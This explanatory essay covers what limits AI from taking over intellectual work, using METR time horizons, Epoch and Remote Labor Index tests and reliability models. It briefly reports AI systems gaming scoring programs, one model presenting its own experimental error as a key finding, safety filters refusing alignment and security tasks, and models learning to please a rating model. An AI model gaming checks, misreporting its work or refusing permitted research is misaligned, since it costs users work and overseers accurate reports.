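# What limits how much intellectual work AI can take over from people

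## What does it mean for AI to take over intellectual work, and what could limit it?

Cognitive labour is work, paid or unpaid, that produces information, a decision or a plan, and that a person could in principle do at a computer. Almost all the work of market research analysts is of this kind. They collect data on consumers and competitors, run surveys, analyse the answers with statistical software, write reports and present them to clients and managers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 941,700 such jobs in 2024, with median pay of $37 an hour. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do much of this work, but people still do most of it. How much of it AI takes over, and how soon, depends on how well the systems reason, what they cost to run, how people work with them, how the parts of a job depend on one another, and how fast firms change.

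A task is a unit of work with its own result, such as a questionnaire or a table of competitors' prices. A job is a bundle of tasks. Most researchers take their task lists from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, count 18,796 tasks across 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, about 18.5 per occupation. These tasks are fairly broad. For example, a single task in *Market Research Analysts & Marketing Specialists*, a public My Next Move profile based on O\*NET, covers turning findings into charts and written text.

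Jobs may not really divide into tasks this way. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Exposure Scores* that a list of tasks leaves out tacit knowledge, relationships and the way one piece of work leads to the next. For example, an analyst who remembers that a certain client distrusts online surveys is doing something valuable that belongs to no single task. Every figure based on task lists has this weakness. Still, nobody has a better unit that covers the whole economy, and tasks at least allow precise questions.

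### Four quantities

Someone who says that AI "can do" three quarters of an analyst's job might mean any of four very different things.

Exposure is the share of tasks that AI could technically perform or speed up, regardless of cost. The most widely cited test comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), a paper led by a team at OpenAI. A task counts as exposed if access to a language model would cut the time a worker needs for it by at least half, at equal quality. This is a weak test, because a person may still spend half the original time on the task. The result also depends on which tool the test assumes. In the 2023 instructions, the model could take in about 2,000 words and had no information about the past year unless the user supplied it. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) keeps the fifty per cent rule but assumes an agent, meaning a model that can carry out a series of actions in a browser and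 a workspace. An analyst's exposure can therefore rise from one study to the next even if the job hasn't changed.

A stricter question is how much work AI does to a usable standard. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers grade AI output from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would receive it. A 1 means someone has to start from scratch, and a 4 to 6 means the output helps but needs editing. A 7 meets the minimum requirements without edits, an 8 matches an average worker and a 9 exceeds one. The success rate is the share of attempts whose output can be used as it is, so it depends on the score required. A 7 is probably good enough for a note to a colleague but may not be for a report that a client is paying for.

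Some work is cheaper to give to AI than to a person. Thompson (2026) and co-author Damian Saccocio argue in the commentary *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI* that firms should judge AI by its full cost per task, including review and correction. Their example is a camera system that spots spoiled ingredients. It costs about as much to build for a corner bakery as for a bread factory, but only the factory saves enough in wages to cover that cost. General-purpose language models cost much less to start using, but someone still has to check their output.

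The last consideration is what work people have actually handed over. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) distinguishes using AI from delegating to it, which usage figures combine. A worker who types a question into a chatbot, perhaps out of curiosity, has used AI, but delegating a task means writing down a goal, a procedure and a set of tools so that an agent can do it repeatedly. Even simple use can be absent for tasks rated as fully exposed to AI. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of authorising drug refills for pharmacies, which the 2023 ratings mark as fully exposed but which Anthropic had not observed Claude doing. It lists legal constraints, special software and required human checks among the possible reasons for such gaps.

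An invented week of forty hours shows how far apart the four can lie.

| Task | Hours | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Settling with the client what the study should answer | 4 | Not exposed: it consists of talking to the client |
| Designing the questionnaire | 5 | The analyst gives it to AI |
| Gathering figures on competitors | 9 | Usable, but checking each figure takes as long as finding it |
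| Analysing the responses | 8 | Cheaper with AI, but the client's contract keeps the data in-house |
| Writing the report | 8 | Exposed, but the drafts miss the client's concerns and need rewriting |
| Presenting the results and answering questions | 6 | Not exposed: it happens in a meeting |

Of the analyst's 40 hours of work that week, 30 are exposed to AI. AI can do 22 of those to a usable standard, 13 would be cheaper with AI, and the analyst has handed over 5. One observer could therefore correctly report 75 per cent, the share of hours exposed, while another correctly reports 12.5 per cent, the share handed over, for the same week and the same AI system.

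As a rule, each of the four quantities sets a rough ceiling on the next, and an estimate of one is poor evidence about the others. But the ceilings don't always hold. Work that fails the "usable as it is" test can still be worth giving to AI in part, because spending two hours repairing a draft report is better than spending eight writing one from scratch. Economists call it partial automation when AI does some of a task and a person does the rest. People also sometimes hand over work that AI does badly, since typing a prompt takes almost no effort.

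### Tokens, inference and time horizon

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of one, and providers charge by the token. Developers train a model once, at great expense, but running the trained model, which is called inference, costs money on every task. That cost depends on much more than the length of the final answer, because a model may first write pages of intermediate reasoning, and an agent that opens files, runs an analysis, finds an error and tries again uses more tokens at each step.

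Suppose that analysing the survey responses takes 4 million tokens at an average of $5 per million (both figures are made up for illustration). The inference cost is then $20, while the analyst's eight hours cost $296 at the median wage. The cost ratio, which is the inference cost of a task divided by what a person would be paid to do it, is about 0.07. By this measure AI is much cheaper, but the ratio leaves out the checking cost, which is the value of the time people spend reviewing the output, not counting time spent correcting or redoing it. Two hours of review cost $74, almost four times as much as the inference.

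A model's ability is harder to put on a scale than its price. One attempt is the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds a stated share of the time, usually half. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* proposed the measure, and the nonprofit evaluator METR publishes current values in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks several times, and fit a logistic curve that links the chance of success to the human time. If p is the chance of success and T the human time in hours, one can write such a curve as

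ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₁₀ T

where a and b come from the data. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the 50 per cent horizon is 10 to the power a/b. Take a = 1.2 and b = 2, again purely for illustration. The 50 per cent horizon is then about four hours. Anyone who wants the model to succeed four times in five has to settle for tasks of about 48 minutes.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon doesn't apply to every four-hour office task, because METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and picks ones with clear instructions and results that a program can score. The people METR times have little background on each task, much like a new hire, so someone who knows the project may need much less than four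 hours.

A task is long in the sense that matters here if later steps depend on what earlier ones find. Finding out why two sources disagree about a competitor's sales is a long task when each explanation turns up a new discrepancy. Sorting a thousand survey comments by topic is a short task repeated a thousand times, and it could be split among a thousand copies of a model. METR (2026) cautions against reading much into horizons of months or years, because its test tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration.

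### Five things that could hold the hand-over back

Reasoning capability is the ability to reach a correct result through steps that depend on one another, which takes more than logic. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth of time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with improved logical reasoning and tool use. A system that lacks these abilities might calculate every average in a survey correctly, overlook that half the respondents misread a question, and base a recommendation on their answers. Weak reasoning limits exposure, and limits the usable share even more.

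Inference cost determines how much of that capability anyone will pay for. Spending more on a larger model or a longer run can often improve the result. Li and colleagues argue that cost rises steeply with accuracy, so good performance on a task may be cheap while near-perfect performance costs disproportionately more. The supply of computing power is also a limit, since people can only buy at a given price per token if there is enough capacity to serve them all.

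Researchers use "the design of human-AI interaction" to mean which parts of the work the system does, what it shows the person, when the person checks and who can overrule whom. Engineers have treated this as a matter of degree for decades, and a 1999 taxonomy cited by Li and colleagues has ten levels of automation. Two analysts using the same model could differ several times over in the effort they spend on checking if one receives a finished forty-page report and has to read all of it with suspicion, while the other has the system stop after each stage and link every figure to its source. With agents, the person's role shifts further, from performing the steps to supervising a whole sequence, and Lee and colleagues note that someone must then set out the goals and the workflow in advance. This may be difficult for some work, since an analyst often learns what the client wanted to know only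 after showing a first draft.

Dependence between tasks limits how much work AI can take over, and a list of tasks doesn't show it. Even if AI cuts the analysis for a report from eight hours to ten minutes, the report will still be late if the client takes until Thursday to confirm which regions to include. A bottleneck task is one that AI cannot yet do and that limits the value of the tasks it can do. In the extreme case, a failure at any one step spoils the whole product. Economists call this the O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Anthropic observes that if most jobs fit this model, effects on employment might appear only when AI has reached every task in the job to some degree.

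Finally, organisations change at their own speed. The analyst's firm may have to renegotiate contracts, decide who is responsible for a wrong number, and find a new way to charge clients if it has always billed by the hour. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on work with Sayash Kapoor, separate invention, innovation and diffusion. A language model is an invention, a code editor built around one is an innovation, and diffusion is the period in which people take up the product and adapt to it. A better model directly speeds up invention. Its effect on innovation and diffusion is less certain, and is the subject of much of the disagreement about AI and work.

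### What is possible and when it happens

"AI won't replace market analysts" can mean that it never will, or only that it won't by 2030. These claims need different evidence, and people who hold one often argue with people who deny the other.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses two estimates to separate what AI could do from what is realistic in practice. Raters first estimate what share of a task AI could complete to a professional standard with full access to data and no cost, regulatory or organisational barriers. They then lower that figure to what is realistic for the median employer, who has to justify the expense, comply with licensing and privacy rules, and work with existing computer systems. Whether readers see the gap between the two estimates as a delay or a permanent limit depends on whether they expect the barriers to fall.

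*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the dispute over how quickly AI will be adopted. Those who expect slow adoption argue that regulatory approval, liability, change management and new infrastructure will cause delays however capable the systems become. They give little weight to ChatGPT reaching 100 million users within two months, because signing up is easy and rebuilding a firm around a technology is hard. Those who expect fast adoption reply that history suggests a lag even for technologies that eventually transform the economy. Electricity took decades to produce measurable productivity gains, and people are taking up AI far faster. They also argue that a sufficiently capable AI system might adapt itself to a firm, learn on the job and remove obstacles to its own use. Both sides can accept that AI will eventually do nearly all of an analyst's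 work, but they disagree about whether progress on the first limit, reasoning, will overcome the fifth, organisational speed.

Li and colleagues argue that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, and that firms would keep people on part of the task even after they had all the time they needed to adjust. A fall in the cost of accuracy might change this, and they expect falling costs to widen the range of work worth automating. Whether a limit is permanent therefore depends on what is assumed to stay fixed. If prices stay at today's level, the nine hours of gathering competitors' figures remain the analyst's work for good, because checking the AI's output cancels the saving. If a later system makes its sources quick to verify, the same limit will only have delayed automation. People who build forecasting models to turn such factors into dates have to decide whether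 each limit they include is permanent or temporary, and leaving one out amounts to assuming that it never constrains automation.

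## How much real intellectual work can the best systems do to a usable standard?

Researchers who graded AI work in 2026 reported success rates ranging from zero to about two thirds. They did not all test the same models, but much of the variation comes from the tasks they chose and how they defined success.

### Checkable tasks and tasks of judgement

The best-known measurement is METR's 50 per cent time horizon, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026), drawing on reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. In the first version of the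 trend, from March 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, so it grew a little more than threefold a year.

METR times professionals in software, machine learning and security who have about five years' experience on average. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The model attempts each task six times independently, and reviewers check the runs for gaming of the scoring program.

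The method is weakest for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, used a suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. By March the suite had few tasks left that the best models could not do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

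The November suite adds tasks that should take people far longer, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. This lets the suite measure longer time horizons, but a horizon of a week is only as accurate as the estimates of how long those tasks take people.

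Changing the tasks can also change the results, even if the models stay the same. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228 in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. On the new suite, the doubling time was 131 days counting from 2023 and 89 days counting from 2024. The latest figure, about 110 days, is between the two, so it is poor evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down.

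Outside checks suggest that the growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

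A tenfold increase in the time people need for a task also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than progress from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

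Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours, and its success rate falls with task length along the invented logistic curve used earlier, with b = 2. It would then succeed on 80 per cent of tasks of about 8 hours and 95 per cent of tasks of about 80 minutes. METR publishes horizons for 80 per cent success but not for 99 per cent, because estimating a 99 per cent horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

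All this concerns work that a program can check. The November update also includes tasks whose results people have to judge. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models have also improved at judgement-heavy work, though the accounts are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" in designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Perhaps a design can pass METR's bar and still not be worth using. Nobody has established a doubling time for this kind of work, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends in it to remain difficult to establish.

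The same divide appears in METR's tests of models before their release. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its ability. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

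METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated. Speedrun results can be timed, but the only measure of an argument's quality is people's ratings. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR based this assessment mainly on the model's speedrun performance and on information from Anthropic, so it is little evidence of better judgement.

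Ordinary work inside AI companies also seems to be harder for models than METR's tasks. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80 per cent success, the horizons expected from METR's trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At those ratios, an expected horizon of one working day would correspond to less than 15 minutes of work inside the companies. The ratios call for some caution because Naam derives the expected horizons from the models' scores on a general index of capabilities, not from METR's measurements of those models.

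### Work judged by an employer or a client

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has tested whether models could do its own employees' work in a series called the Epoch Automation Reports. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) gave models tasks that staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the criteria they would use to judge a colleague. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65 per cent.

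This figure is the share of grading points that the output met. None of the tasks was done to a usable standard, since Hong and colleagues would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. The missing points may be the ones that matter most. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A report with that kind of error could meet most of the grading points and still leave its reader worse informed than having no report.

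Newer models have not changed this result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a November follow-up, tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met the standard for employees. Under this standard, the average score could rise a good deal before any task passed.

Eleven tasks from one research institute are a small sample, and the way Epoch maintains the set makes the result of "none" look worse than it is. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch removes every task that a model learns to do, only tasks that models fail will remain.

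The project grew out of a test that Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, ran in February on three tasks from his own job. The standard in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) was whether Ho would use the result. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each attempt.

The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions differed vastly from the original's, and some features were missing. For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data Ho supplied. After giving two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, Ho still thought it would be easier to start from scratch. The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes Ho about two hours of tedious work. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to one of them and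 made up the footnotes.

Newer models have replaced all of these systems, so Ho's forecasts are now more interesting than the failures. He gave AI even odds of succeeding at the website by late 2027, at the copying by mid-2028 and at the article by around the end of 2028. He expected the website to come first even though it would take a person several days and the copying takes two hours. He cites a METR finding that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline ones. Ho also assumed that the headline horizon would reach about one day by the end of 2026, but it has reached about a week, so his date for the website may well be too late.

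*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies a client's standard instead of an employer's. It contains 240 real projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. Each comes with the brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The projects cover 23 categories, from architecture and game development to data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large projects raised the mean to 28.9 hours and about $630.

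Trained evaluators and subject experts judge whether the AI's product satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. They agreed with one another more than 94 per cent of the time. In 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of the projects, or about six.

That result predates several generations of models, so it can't describe current ones. The sample also doesn't cover the whole remote labour market. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that need interaction with people, which probably makes AI look more capable, and back-end software development, which probably makes it look less capable. But the problem they found with grading is still relevant. They first tried detailed rubrics for each project and found that a product could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially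 in design. Any rubric score, including Epoch's 65 per cent, could overstate quality in the same way.

### Shorter tasks and professional benchmarks

AI does much better on single pieces of text. In the MIT FutureTech study by Mertens and colleagues, experienced workers graded AI output more than 60,000 times, on over 6,000 text-based tasks from the Labor Department's database. Thompson reports that the most capable models produced work that was usable without changes about two thirds of the time. The study's threshold for usable work is a point below an average worker's standard, so some of that work falls short of what an average worker would produce.

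This study covers a far wider range of work than Epoch's, and its graders know the work they are grading. But they don't have to act on the answers they read, so a wrong market size in a well-written summary might go unnoticed until someone uses it to set a budget. The study is also limited to text, which leaves out much of what the Remote Labor Index tests, such as audio, video and three-dimensional design.

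GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark made with the help of hundreds of experts, consists of realistic tasks from a wide range of US occupations. By February, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it, and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better, according to Epoch AI. The same article includes Ho's three failures. Ho explains the difference by arguing that a benchmark researchers can run quickly and regularly has to consist of clean, closed tasks, while much of a real job is neither clean nor closed.

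SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, made its benchmark GDPx much harder. The firm wrote the 206 tasks with 14 specialised data suppliers, and they cover eleven fields, including chip design, law, finance and software engineering. The best model scored 12 per cent when the benchmark launched on 1 November. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4 per cent.

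Part of the shortfall is unrelated to ability, because safety filters sometimes stop the leading models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended), and a refusal lowers the score. Legal and financial tasks earn either full marks or nothing by default. Kan and colleagues also chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, and deliberately left out others such as government and real estate. The score of 19.3 per cent is useful for comparing models that score almost alike on easier tests, but for these reasons it doesn't estimate how much of the economy's intellectual work AI can do.

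### Why the answers differ

Some of these results sound contradictory and needn't be. Suppose that a freelance project has nine parts, that a model does each part to a usable standard two thirds of the time, and that a failure in one part doesn't make failure in another more likely. The chance that all nine parts are usable is

(2/3)⁹ ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 per cent. So a system could succeed on two thirds of short tasks, as in the FutureTech study, and still satisfy almost none of the clients in the Remote Labor Index. The close match with the index's 2.5 per cent depends on choosing nine parts. Real failures also tend to come together, which would raise the figure, and the two studies covered different kinds of work. But the gap between them is no larger than the length of the projects could produce.

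Partial credit widens the gap between rubric scores and client acceptance. If six of a project's nine parts are good, it scores 67 per cent on a rubric that weights them equally, but a client who needs all nine rejects it. Both assessments are correct. Someone who plans to finish the work anyway may care more about the rubric score, although finding the three bad parts could still take longer than fixing them.

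Results may also depend on what the system knows when it starts. METR writes self-contained tasks and generally gives the people it times the same instructions as the AI. In the Remote Labor Index, the freelancers who did the original work supplied the brief and files, which contain the necessary information. Epoch's models had to find more of it themselves, and Ho thought that Claude's article suffered partly because Claude knew too little about how he likes to write. Yet missing context can't explain everything, because the best agent in the Remote Labor Index succeeded on only 2.5 per cent of the projects even with the context supplied.

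The same work can score differently depending on how it is assessed. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people assess the result as a whole than when a program scores it. A colleague can still refuse to accept code that passes every automatic test.

For a market research analyst, the most relevant test of AI therefore depends on how the output will be used. The FutureTech figure is probably the closest guide for a summary that a colleague will read and correct. If a report goes straight to a client, the Epoch results are a closer guide, and they don't support sending it unread.

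### Two meanings of a two-thirds success rate

Even within one study, a success rate of two thirds can describe two very different systems. Thompson points out that AI may do some tasks well every time and others badly, or it may succeed at any given task only some of the time. If the analyst has thirty recurring tasks, AI might always succeed at twenty and always fail at the other ten, or it might have a two-thirds chance of succeeding at each one.

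| Chance that... | Twenty tasks always succeed, ten never | Every task succeeds two thirds of the time |
|---|---|---|
| one attempt at a random task is usable | 67% | 67% |
| two attempts at the same random task are both usable | 67% | 44% |
| at least one of three attempts at it is usable | 67% | 96% |
| five tasks chosen for their good record are all usable | 100% | 13% |

In the first case, once the analyst has found out which twenty tasks are safe, they can hand those over and stop checking. Retrying the other ten is useless. In the second case, the analyst has to check every task, but retrying a failed one is worthwhile if they can tell a good result from a bad one with little effort.

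Researchers can tell the two cases apart by running each task more than once. If pᵢ is the chance of success on task i, the chance that two attempts at a randomly chosen task both succeed is

(mean of pᵢ)² + variance of pᵢ

If AI has the same two-thirds chance of success at every task, the variance is zero and the result is 4/9. If it always succeeds at two thirds of the tasks and never at the rest, the variance is 2/9 and the result is 6/9. A single overall success rate gives the mean but not the variance.

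Real systems seem to fall between succeeding at random and succeeding predictably. METR looked at how GPT-5, now an old model, did on software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of success on each mixed task, two attempts at a randomly chosen task would both succeed about 42 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if every task were a coin toss and 50 per cent if it always succeeded at half the tasks and always failed at the other half. By this measure GPT-5 was more predictable than random, but a user would still have had to find out which tasks belonged to which third.

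Showing that a model reliably succeeds at a task takes many trials. In METR's data, "always" means in every run, normally six per task. A model with a true success rate of 90 per cent has a 53 per cent chance of passing all six. To be 95 per cent confident that the success rate on a task is at least 99 per cent, one would need about 300 consecutive successes. An analyst who delegated one report a week to the model would need almost six years to complete that many runs, and the model would have changed many times by then.

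## Why do systems that reason well still fail at long or loosely defined work?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. Yet when Epoch AI tested six models on its staff's ordinary work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of employees. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

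This is partly because of how developers train the models. Errors may also build up over a long task, and the models can't learn a job by doing it the way a new employee does.

### What training rewards

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, then train it further to make it more useful. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods for this further training: imitating example answers, learning from people's preferences between answers, and practising on problems whose answers a program can check. The last method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has driven much of the progress in mathematics and coding.

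The model attempts a problem many times, and a program marks each attempt right or wrong. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. Nobody has to show it how to solve the problem, so it can find methods its trainers don't know.

A right-or-wrong mark contains very little information. In *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese-language report of a September 2026 discussion between three researchers and Patel 张, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra says this can be an advantage. A model that imitates an example has to match every token of the example's reasoning, including the many that don't matter, whereas a model trained on the mark learns only whether its attempt worked. But models learn slowly this way. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that in an hour of such training a model can take in between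 a thousand and a million times less information than it otherwise could. The problem is worst for long tasks, because a model that receives a single "wrong" after a thousand steps learns almost nothing about which step to change.

Judgement is harder still to train. A program can check that the percentages in a market research report match the survey data, but it can't check whether the report answers the question the client cares about. A developer could pay experienced analysts to rate drafts, but this is slow and the analysts won't always agree. Another model could rate the drafts instead, but then the first model may learn to write whatever the second model rates highly.

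Sometimes nobody can tell whether an answer is right until long after it is given. If a report recommends launching a product, nobody will know for a year or so whether that was good advice, and by then a competitor may have changed its prices. A copy of a model that finishes a mathematics problem every five minutes can get 288 grades a day, while one that waits a year for each result gets a single, unreliable grade a year. Newsroom America gives the choice of a new research direction as another case where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson points out that the wait can be a century for conceptual breakthroughs in mathematics.

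Products that act in the world have a similar problem. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars and agents that book travel, which have to fail in real use before they can learn from those failures. Developers must wait for that data, and people may not want the system to make its mistakes on them.

Reinforcement learning may even worsen a model's taste in some respects. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, says in the same discussion as Millidge that models trained this way keep reusing the same themes and character names in their fiction. He also says that developers need large teams for this stage of training because people have to decide how a model should behave in many different situations, as 张 reports.

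### Does skill at checkable work carry over?

If reasoning skill transfers from one kind of work to another, weak training signals for judgement matter less, because a model could learn to reason by training on mathematics and then use the skill on a client's report.

There is some evidence that this happens. Patel notes that developers built the first reasoning models around school mathematics and simple coding problems, and that the models turned out to be useful in many other fields. He also observes that GPT-6 does nearly everything far better than GPT-3 did. METR's ratings of the AI tests that models design have also risen over the past year.

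Other evidence suggests that the carry-over is weak. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) described a supply chain of companies building practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. An analyst who knows one spreadsheet program can pick up another in a few days. If models could do the same, developers would have much less reason to pay for this practice.

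The carry-over seems incomplete even within mathematics. Models have been better at finding counterexamples than at developing new theories, and Ord writes that there is very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that models solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. That is a good answer for problems people have already stated, but it applies less to the analyst, who spends the first four hours of the week working out with the client what the study should answer.

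None of this evidence isolates the effect of training on tasks with checkable answers. Developers combine it with preference training over many rounds, so when a model's judgement improves, outsiders can't tell which method was responsible. The evidence fits a modest carry-over from checkable tasks to judgement, which improves with each generation of models but more slowly than mathematics and code.

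Lack of checking can't be the whole explanation, though, because AI systems also struggle with long tasks that programs can score. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison on AI research tasks in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the people scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are now well out of date, and people surely pull ahead at a different point now, but the comparison shows that an agent can do much better than people early in a task and much worse by the end.

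### How errors build up over a long task

Perhaps long tasks are hard simply because they offer more chances to fail. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal error in every hour of a task, where the hours are those a skilled person would need. If it gets through one hour with probability q, it gets through t hours with probability q multiplied by itself t times. The 50 per cent time horizon, T50, is the length at which this product has fallen to a half, so the chance of success is

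S(t) = 0.5^(t/T50)

Ord proposed this model in 2025. It has the same form as radioactive decay, with the time horizon as the half-life. It implies that an agent that has got through 30 hours of a 40-hour task is exactly as likely to fail in the next hour as it was in the first, which is odd for a reasoning system.

To find the longest task an agent can do with a required chance of success, one turns the formula round:

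t = T50 × ln(S) / ln(0.5)

On METR's tasks, the best models reach a horizon of about 40 hours at a 50 per cent success rate. For 80 per cent success, the ratio of the logarithms is 0.322, which gives a horizon of about 13 hours. For 99 per cent, it is 0.0145, which gives about 35 minutes. METR says that some tasks, especially ones where mistakes are costly and hard to spot, are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 per cent or more. At 98 per cent, the same calculation gives 70 minutes, so a firm that needs this reliability can trust an agent with little more than an hour's work, even if the agent has a 50 per cent chance of finishing a week's work.

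The rival model lets the failure rate change as the task goes on:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T50)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model again. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls with time, in proportion to t^(k−1). At k = 0.6, for example, each doubling of the time since the start cuts the failure rate by about 24 per cent. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* gives 0.6 as a typical value for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table below shows the chances of success, with the same 40-hour horizon in every column.

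| Task length | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents' estimated k (0.6) | People's estimated k (0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | 93% | 84% |
| 8 hours | 87% | 77% | 68% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 160 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 400 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

For a task of ten working weeks, the constant-rate agent succeeds about once in a thousand attempts and the agent with k = 0.6 about once in sixteen. But the second agent's falling failure rate makes it less reliable on short tasks. The longest task it can complete with 80 per cent success takes 6 hours rather than 13, and the longest with 99 per cent success takes about 2 minutes rather than 35.

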